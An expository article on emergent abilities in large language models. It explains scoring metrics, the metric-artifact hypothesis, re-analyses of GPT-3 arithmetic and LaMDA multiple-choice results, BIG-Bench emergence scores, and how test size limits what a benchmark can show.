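# Competing Explanations for Emergent Abilities in Language Models, and How the Metric-Artifact Hypothesis Fares Against Them

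## Emergent abilities and how they are measured

An emergent ability is one that smaller language models lack and larger ones have, and that seems to appear suddenly, with no sign of it in the smaller models' results. Three-digit addition is the usual example. The versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) almost never get such a sum right, while the version with 175 billion gets about four in five right. Researchers disagree about what causes these jumps. Some think that large models acquire something that small ones lack entirely. Others defend the metric-artifact hypothesis, according to which models improve steadily with size and the jump comes from how researchers score the answers. There are several other explanations, and many are compatible with one another.

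### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. In GPT-3, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of general text and repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

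The error on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A probability of 1 means an error of 0, a probability of 0.5 an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 an error of 3.0. The pretraining loss is the average of this over all *T* tokens of the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This number behaves very regularly. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes), as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For size the law is

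$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *N_c* a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. With the paper's constant, a model of 1 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.38 and one of 2 billion about 2.25, so the typical probability of the right token creeps up from 9.3% to 10.5%. Some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a common variant with a floor, $L(C) = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$, in which only the part of the loss above $L_{\infty}$ shrinks. Scaling laws for the loss are still the best characterised ones, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes.

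A developer can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, but cannot tell from that estimate whether the model will be able to add. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what the model does. If one training token in a million is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 0, the pretraining loss falls by 0.000005, which is too little to notice.

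### The definition, and two examples

Most later work starts from the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), under which an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...". On a plot of performance against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it, so extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper within four years.

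Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who proposed the metric-artifact hypothesis in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call the two marks of an emergent ability sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness refers to the shape of the curve of performance against model scale, and unpredictability refers to whether the change could have been forecast from smaller models. An ability can have either property without the other. For example, performance can jump steeply at exactly the scale where someone calculated that it would.

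Many of the examples in the 2022 paper use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. The arithmetic example comes from the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3's developers generated 2,000 random problems of each type, such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. The largest model scored about 25% on four-digit problems and 9 to 10% on five-digit problems. It had probably not memorised the sums, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

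Wei and colleagues show the same pattern on a mixed arithmetic test. GPT-3's accuracy starts to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters, and that of LaMDA, a Google model, only at 68 billion, so the threshold does not depend on arithmetic alone. Researchers still score newer models on exact answers to arithmetic problems. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98% of its multiplications right to 15 significant digits when it could reason at length first, and 14% with minimal reasoning.

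The other example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam with four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected its questions from practice tests in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

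A smaller test, Word in Context, shows most clearly how badly forecasts can go wrong. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when the prompt held one solved example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and suggested a different type of model. Google's PaLM then passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that change. But size alone does not explain performance either. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not, and they name better training data as a possible reason.

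### Four ways to score one answer

How suddenly an ability seems to appear depends partly on the metric used to measure it. For example, the GPT-3 paper includes the sample question "What is 98 plus 45?", whose answer is 143. Suppose that three imaginary models, each better than the one before, spread all their probability over the same four answers, which can also serve as the options of a multiple-choice question.

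| Model | 143 (correct) | 133 | 144 | 153 | Exact match | Multiple-choice accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Exact match is 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. If each model outputs its most probable answer, A and B output 133 and score 0, while C outputs 143 and scores 1.

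Multiple-choice accuracy is 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the other options. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Multiple-choice accuracy agrees with exact match in the toy example, but the two differ on real tests. Guessing among four options scores 25%, while guessing an open answer scores close to zero under exact match because the answer can be wrong in many ways, including a stray word after the right number.

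Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct text, so lower is better. It is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, but computed only on the answer to this question. For model B it is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. If the answer has several tokens, their negative log-likelihoods add up. Suppose 143 is split into the tokens "14" and "3". Model B gives "14" a probability of 0.50, because 143 and 144 both begin with it, and then gives "3" a probability of 0.76. The product is still 0.38, so the total is still 0.97.

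The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better here too. For a single question with *K* options, in the form that Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, use,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(o_k - p_k)^2$$

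where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to option *k*, and $o_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score on a whole test is the average over its questions. For model B the sum comes to (1 − 0.38)² + 0.42² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.58. A model that spread its probability evenly over four options would get 0.75. Unlike the negative log-likelihood, the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability divides among the wrong options.

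Between B and C, only four percentage points of probability move from a wrong answer to the right one. Exact match and accuracy go from 0 to 1, while negative log-likelihood and the Brier score shift by about a tenth. These last two are continuous metrics, meaning that a small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the score. Between A and B the model improves a great deal, but exact match and accuracy stay at 0. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei calls the all-or-nothing metrics "hard" and the likelihood-based ones "soft". A benchmark curve does not have to jump the way a single question's score does, because a benchmark averages over many questions, and different questions can change from wrong to right at different model sizes.

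*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a real case much like the toy one. Models of the GPT-3 family were asked who the first and second US presidents were. The smallest models put hardly any probability on the right names. Larger ones put most of the probability on George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones got both right. Throughout, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly with size.

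### Three curves that are easy to confuse

The horizontal axis matters as much as the vertical one. Papers on emergence plot performance against at least three different things.

The original plots show performance against model size or training compute, with one point per finished model. The choice of axis can change how models compare. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and much more text. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points above Gopher. The two models have about the same position on a compute axis, but on a size axis Chinchilla falls well below Gopher despite its higher score.

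A plot of performance against pretraining loss doesn't show whether a model reached its loss through more parameters or more data. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text, and found that their scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve. The comparison works only if the training text, vocabulary and architecture stay fixed, since changing the vocabulary alone changes the loss. Wei and colleagues had already drawn a similar plot for MMLU, using perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text. It looked much like their compute plot because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in their models.

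The remaining curve tracks a single model across training checkpoints, with training steps on the horizontal axis. After a short initial phase, the overall loss usually falls smoothly here too, but individual skills need not improve smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes skills that appear abruptly during pretraining. The paper distinguishes this from "grokking", in which a model suddenly gets better at new examples long after its training loss has settled.

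A score can jump on one of these plots but not on another. Suppose a score climbs steadily as the loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0. That reduction in loss requires about 3.5 times as many parameters under the size law of Kaplan and colleagues. The PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the entire climb could fall between two adjacent models and look like a jump on a plot against size. Conversely, if a skill appears suddenly during training but every model trains long enough to acquire it, the finished models all have the skill and the plot against size is flat.

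### What hangs on it, and the candidate explanations

Ganguli and colleagues point out that harmful abilities might appear only at large scale, as addition did in GPT-3, and be hard to anticipate. If so, a developer who finds no dangerous abilities in a small model has learned little about whether the next, larger one will have them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a dangerous skill is much harder to contain if it appears suddenly than if it grows along a predictable path. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many readers took the 2022 paper as evidence that forecasting such abilities is hopeless. If the small models were improving all along and the score didn't show it, a better score might give developers warning.

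Complex-systems researchers use the word "emergence" more strictly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve it for cases where a network forms new, simpler internal representations that support its performance, whether or not that performance jumps.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all of them. These are the candidates:

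- The scoring rule turns steady improvement into a jump.
- The test has too few questions to register the small successes of small models, or there are too few models to show the shape of the curve.
- In multiple-choice tests, the probabilities of the wrong options shift along with that of the right one, and this keeps accuracy flat before it rises.
- The ability appears only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value.
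- The smaller models have had too little training on the task, on its format or on the kind of prompt that the test uses.
- Training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their random choices, either learn the skill or do not, and a plot with one run per size turns that luck into a jump.
- The model learns an internal mechanism suddenly, while its overall loss goes on falling smoothly.

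## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues' metric-artifact hypothesis attributes reported jumps mainly to metrics that distort the per-token error rate, and to a lesser extent to tests with too few questions to detect small models' occasional successes. The BIG-Bench paper, which introduced a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had already reported that accuracy on a task can jump while the loss does not, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer and colleagues developed this idea into a formula and a set of predictions.

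Schaeffer and colleagues make a narrower claim than the word "mirage" suggests. They allow that language models can have emergent abilities, and argue only that some of the reported ones appear to be products of the analysis. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics", but in the final version they softened this to say that the choice of metric "can" explain them. They also leave room for a rival explanation from Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law itself has a break, so that performance really does start to improve at a different rate beyond a certain size. They think each explanation could be true of some abilities.

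### From the loss to the score

Take a family of models and a task whose answers are several tokens long. Suppose that the loss per token on the correct answers follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\; \alpha < 0$$

The exponent is negative, so the loss shrinks as *N* grows. The power law is only for illustration, and another smooth decline would serve as well. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, that probability is

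$$p = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

Now let *L* stand for the number of tokens in the answer. Exact match requires all of them to be right. If each token is right with the same probability *p*, whatever happens to the others, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to change, insert or delete to turn the output into the target. For an output of the right length it is at most the number of wrong tokens, and on average

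$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

The true figure is a little higher, because missing and surplus tokens also count as errors. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics come out like this:

| Probability of each token, *p* | Loss per token | Exact match, *p*⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
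| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.4 to 0.6 removes one wrong token on average and adds 7 percentage points to exact match, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 removes one more and adds 25 points. Someone who tested only the models at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would see exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 59%. These are not far from GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which were below 1%, 8% and 80%. If they counted wrong tokens instead, they would see averages of 3, 2 and 0.5, with no jump.

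Longer answers make the effect stronger. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 produces a flawless answer 80% of the time if the answer is one token long, and about 1% of the time if it is twenty tokens long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same arithmetic to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps that it can complete with success rate *s* is

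$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes tasks of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy per step, that length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. On a benchmark of 50-step tasks, models with these three accuracies would score about 0.5%, 61% and 95%. The first improvement looks like a new ability, though the error rate per step has only fallen from 10% to 1%.

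Exact match equals *e* raised to the power −*L* × loss, so its logarithm is −*L* times the loss. Exact match should therefore rise without a jump when plotted on a logarithmic axis, provided the test has enough questions to distinguish a score of 0.1% from zero.

Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, because the answer is often a single letter, and raising *p* to the power of 1 leaves it unchanged. The distortion comes from marking a question correct only once the right option becomes the most probable one, as happened between models B and C in the example of 98 plus 45. A whole benchmark jumps in this way only if many of its questions cross that cut-off at about the same model size. This is guaranteed in a mathematical model where every question is equally hard, but not in a real test.

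### How far the assumptions hold

The formula for exact match holds only if the tokens are equally hard and independent of one another. The larger argument also depends on the loss on this particular task falling smoothly. All three assumptions are doubtful, and some matter more than others.

The assumption of equal difficulty is the easiest to break. If four of the five tokens are nearly certain, at 0.99 each, and the fifth has probability *p*, exact match is 0.99⁴ × *p*, or about 0.96*p*. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, exact match rises from 0.19 to 0.38, 0.58 and 0.77. This is a straight line, so the metric creates no jump. If the score on such a task did jump between two models, the probability of the hard token must have jumped too. The effective exponent is therefore roughly the number of hard tokens, which may be much smaller than the length of the answer.

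Some digits of an arithmetic answer are much harder to get right than others. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two open models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to multiply numbers of three to five digits, and measured accuracy at each position of the answer. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy in the middle fell to about 10%, especially for the longer numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the factors' leading digits largely determine the first, whereas a middle digit depends on several partial products and their carries. Because such a product still has more than one hard digit, exact-match scoring still makes steady improvement look more sudden, but less so than if all six to ten digits were equally hard.

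General text may be even more uneven. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest. Errors are common in the key tokens, while the others are easy because grammar and the surrounding words largely determine them. The paper cites an earlier estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. If the number of key tokens grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, the chance of a flawless text falls as a power of the length, much more slowly than the exponential fall that would occur if all tokens were equally prone to error.

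When Schaeffer and colleagues apply their formula to sums, they count each digit as one token, but GPT-3 doesn't divide numbers that way. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's vocabulary has single tokens for some three-digit strings and not for others, so 710 may be one token and 711 two, and that it splits four-digit numbers in several ways. The exponent for a five-digit answer can therefore be well below five. Later models are more regular. GPT-3.5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, which causes errors when the answer to a sum is longer than either of the numbers added. It got only 8.25% of these sums right, and in nearly all the others it wrote the first three digits correctly and the fourth one wrongly. Singh and Strouse then put commas into the numbers, which forces the model to group the digits from the right. Accuracy on a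 mixed set of long additions rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, so errors at the fourth digit had accounted for most of the failures.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they defend the formula because its curves look like the published ones. The probability of a whole answer is always the product of its tokens' probabilities, even without independence, as long as each factor is the probability of a token *given that the earlier ones are right*. The loss measures exactly these conditional probabilities. The false assumption becomes a problem when someone instead takes the share of digits that a model gets right in its own outputs and raises it to the power *L*.

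In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) had open models multiply two five-digit numbers and measured the probability each model gave to the correct last digit. For Llama 2-13B, this averaged 0.13 when the model had produced the earlier digits itself, often wrongly, and 0.43 when the experimenters supplied the correct ones. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55. The last digit can be calculated without the earlier ones, so making one mistake seems in itself to make a model more likely to make another.

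Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in longer tasks. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The more wrong totals they inserted in earlier turns, the worse the models did on later ones. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not.

Exact match curves *less* with *p* when errors cluster. In the extreme case, five tokens with *p* = 0.6 are either all right or all wrong together. The expected number of wrong tokens is still 2, but exact match is 0.6 instead of 0.08, and it rises in a straight line with *p*. Differences between questions have a similar effect. If half the questions on a test have *p* = 0.95 and half have *p* = 0.4, the average *p* is 0.675, whose fifth power is 0.14, but the exact-match score is 0.39 because the model gets most of the easy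 half right. Schaeffer and colleagues openly simplify this in an appendix, where they replace the average of a quantity with the exponential of its average logarithm, which they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry".

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the formula itself on recent models. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, over eight tasks such as addition, multiplication and reversing a list, and varied the length of the task. Independent errors at a constant rate *r*, which would give an accuracy of (1 − *r*)^*L*, fit the results poorly. In the model that they propose instead, small errors accumulate in the network's attention mechanism, the part that draws information from earlier tokens, and the output goes wrong once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. The general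 formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions *q* in which an error can plausibly go. With *q* = 2, accuracy on a task of length *c* comes to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^{2})}$$

With *r* = 0.001, this gives an accuracy of over 99% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. Accuracy stays near perfect for longer and then drops faster than it would with independent errors, which would give 88%, 67% and 26% if their rate were chosen to match the middle figure. The general formula fit most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switches methods as the numbers get longer.

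These experiments vary task length but not the model, so they don't test the metric-artifact hypothesis directly. They do suggest that the hypothesis can hold even if its formula is wrong. On a task of length 100, the equation gives 10% accuracy at a noise rate of 0.001, 28% at 0.0003, 63% at 0.0001 and 96% at 0.00003. If noise rates fall steadily as models get larger, exact-match accuracy will still stay low for a while and then climb steeply.

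The argument depends much more on the assumption that loss on the task is smooth. The derivation proves that a smooth loss is compatible with a jump in the score, but not that GPT-3's loss on sums was smooth. Kaplan and colleagues measured their power law on general text, whose average loss can hide an abrupt change in a single skill. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have seen sharp transitions in the loss on individual examples.

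The loss also falls far too slowly under the general law to produce the table above. For *p* to rise from 0.4 to 0.95, the loss per token has to shrink by a factor of about 18. At the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, this would take some 10¹⁶ times as many parameters. The smallest and largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested differ by a factor of 500. For the loss on the answers to shrink that much within this range, it would need an exponent of about 0.46, six times as large. This is quite possible, since loss can fall at different rates on different kinds of text. But the steady fall of the pretraining loss is therefore weak evidence about any particular skill, and researchers have to measure the skill directly.

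### Re-scoring GPT-3's sums

Schaeffer and colleagues did so with the model family that had supplied the best-known example. In March 2023 OpenAI offered the public four models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT line, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. (InstructGPT models are versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions.) The researchers had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They collected outputs at sampling temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens according to its own probabilities. The derivation describes the temperature 1 case.

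"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the formula to make three predictions before testing them. Scoring by token edit distance instead of exact match should turn the jump into a steady improvement. Each extra token in the answer should cut exact-match accuracy by a constant factor and add a roughly constant amount to the edit distance. A larger set of test questions should show that even the small models sometimes get a sum completely right.

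On exact match, the four models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, they improved gradually with model size, so the difference between the two curves came from the scoring. Answer length affected both metrics approximately as predicted, and with more questions all the models scored above chance.

The curves fit the mathematical model less closely than the word "predictable" implies. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that several of the edit-distance curves for multiplication and addition are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues compare the curves with their model by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. Four models are also few for judging the shape of a curve, particularly with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.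 Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, its answer is one edit from correct but off by 7,000. There is a separate dispute over whether a smoother score under a different metric settles anything about the original ability.

Some evidence against the metric explanation predated the mirage paper. Wei and colleagues had scored three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes out its answer, using every metric that BIG-Bench provides for them. These included BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit to answers that resemble the target. Performance on all three tasks jumped under every metric, and Wei and colleagues concluded that exact match could not fully explain the jumps.

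But partial credit is not enough to make a metric smooth. BLEU calculates what proportion of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference text, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, so if one is zero, the whole score is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of the output "hello there general" with an identical reference text. The words, pairs and triple all match, but a three-word text has no run of four, so a perfect answer gets a BLEU score of 0. ROUGE-L-Sum combines the longest sequences of words that the output shares with one or more reference texts, which favours models that already make few errors. In simulations, both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%. So the three tasks don't refute the hypothesis, but they don't support it either, since nobody had shown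 that the jumps disappear under a smooth metric.

### Re-scoring LaMDA's choices

Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test the part of the hypothesis about long answers. To test the part about the cut-off in multiple-choice scoring, they used LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had published that model family's outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped with model size, and the jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs with the Brier score.

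This is the more direct of the two tests because it uses the probabilities the model gave to the options and needs no assumption about tokens. But it is very small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in the comparison and note that one of them, matching Swahili proverbs with English ones, hadn't shown a jump under accuracy, which leaves two tasks from one family. At the time, nobody outside Google and DeepMind could run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla or see their outputs, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test on the models with the most reported abilities.

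### Making jumps on purpose

If harsh scoring is enough to create an emergent ability, researchers should be able to create one in a field where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image models to test this because they knew of no abrupt transitions in them.

Their first case is a family of autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. Trained on small photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR100, the networks rebuilt images more and more accurately as the narrow layer widened, and the average squared error fell smoothly. The researchers then invented a new metric, the share of the *M* test images whose squared error is below some cut-off *c*:

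$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 < c\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's copy, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For certain values of *c*, small networks score close to zero and the score rises suddenly for larger ones. The curve looks much like a published curve for a BIG-Bench task on the periodic table.

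The other two cases use all-or-nothing scoring, like exact match. In one, transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learned to name handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but the rise became a jump when a model got credit only for naming every character in a short sequence correctly. An older kind of image network showed the same pattern with handwritten digits. With ten digits to a group, a network that reads 70% of single digits correctly gets 3% of the groups right, one at 90% gets 35%, and one at 98% gets 82%.

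GPT-3's sums violate the assumption that errors are independent, but the digit experiment comes close to meeting it, because the digits in a group are separate images and a mistake on one does not affect the next. The experiment therefore shows clearly that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but it is not evidence that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models, where researchers cannot set the underlying improvement and have to infer it.

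### Counting the cases in BIG-Bench

The remaining evidence is statistical. Schaeffer and colleagues reason that if large models really acquired new abilities at a certain size, the jump on a given task should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas if the metric is responsible, jumps should appear mostly under a few harsh metrics. BIG-Bench can be used to check this because it covers many tasks, scores several model families and often applies more than one metric to the same task.

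To find jumps automatically, they used a score that the makers of BIG-Bench had devised. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the results of *n* models in order of size. Then

$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the best and worst results, and it is positive if the best model is larger than the worst. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Four models that improve in equal steps get a score of 3. A high score means the total gain is many times larger than the typical step, as it would be if nearly all the gain came at once.

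Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence on any task. Several of these were harsh, including exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum.

How much this proves depends on what counts as a high emergence score. The paper's text gives no cut-off, and Berti and colleagues put it at 100, which they consider very strict. Their counterexample is a set of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which most people would call a jump. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10. Dividing the total gain of 85 points by that median gives an emergence score of only 8.5.

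The emergence score depends heavily on the choice of four models and on noise among the small ones. Scores of 5%, 6%, 5% and 90% give an emergence score of 85, still below the threshold of 100, although three models mostly fail and the fourth nearly masters the task. The results of the four GPT-3 models on MMLU, a standard example of emergence, give a score of about 17. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergence, but MMLU falls below even that range. Because the measure is so demanding, finding no emergence under 34 metrics is less striking than it sounds.

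Besides the formula, Schaeffer and colleagues used a list that Wei compiled by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list applies the 2022 paper's definition and has 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 17 for GPT-3 models, 8 for LaMDA and 42 for PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues count these cases under only 4 of the 39 metrics, with multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounting for more than 92% of them.

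That is what the hypothesis predicts, but the paper doesn't say what share of all BIG-Bench tasks these two metrics score. If that share were also nine out of ten, then nine out of ten emergent abilities would fall under them even if the metric had nothing to do with emergence. The paper also notes that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that jumps under the harsh metrics generally don't appear under the others. This is a better argument, though it depends on the same strict emergence score.

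Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few curves would look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of possible curves, each with a handful of points.

The other 8% or so of the hand-labelled cases are those that Wei found under some other metric. Their jumps may still be artifacts, because other metrics can be just as harsh, as BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum are. Some jumps among the 92% may also be real, since an ability that arrived abruptly would jump under exact match too. Telling real jumps from artifacts requires the models' actual outputs and probabilities, and Schaeffer and colleagues had neither for the 42 PaLM tasks, which make up well over half of the list.

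## Too few test questions and too few models

On a short test, a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually look as if it cannot add. This is the statistical part of the metric-artifact hypothesis.

### What a test of a given size can show

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails all *n* questions on a test is

$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-p)^n$$

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test. That chance is still 14% with 2,000 questions, the number GPT-3's developers used for each type of arithmetic problem, and falls below 1% with 5,000. A score of zero on 200 questions rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1.5%.

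Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as 1 divided by the number of questions. On 200 questions the score moves in steps of half a percentage point, so it can't be 0.1%. They add that poor resolution affects exact match more than gentler metrics, because exact match turns moderate error rates into tiny success rates. Suppose a model gets each of five tokens right 25% of the time, independently. It gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time, so it will probably get none of the 200 questions right. But those 200 answers contain 1,000 tokens, enough to measure the 25% to within about 3 points.

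Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because even a model that knows nothing gets some questions right. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random deviation from the true rate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For blind guessing on 100 four-option questions, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. If one model scores 25% and another 30%, the gap is smaller than the standard error of the difference between them, which is about 6 points. A 5-point gap would need about 640 questions to reach two standard errors. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so its standard error near chance is under half a point. The smaller GPT-3 models scored about 25% on it, so a shortage of questions cannot explain why their scores were flat.

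### More questions for GPT-3

To test this part of their hypothesis, Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra questions for both of their GPT-3 arithmetic tasks and kept exact match as the metric. Even the smallest of the four models scored above chance. So the small models had appeared to score zero because the test had too few questions.

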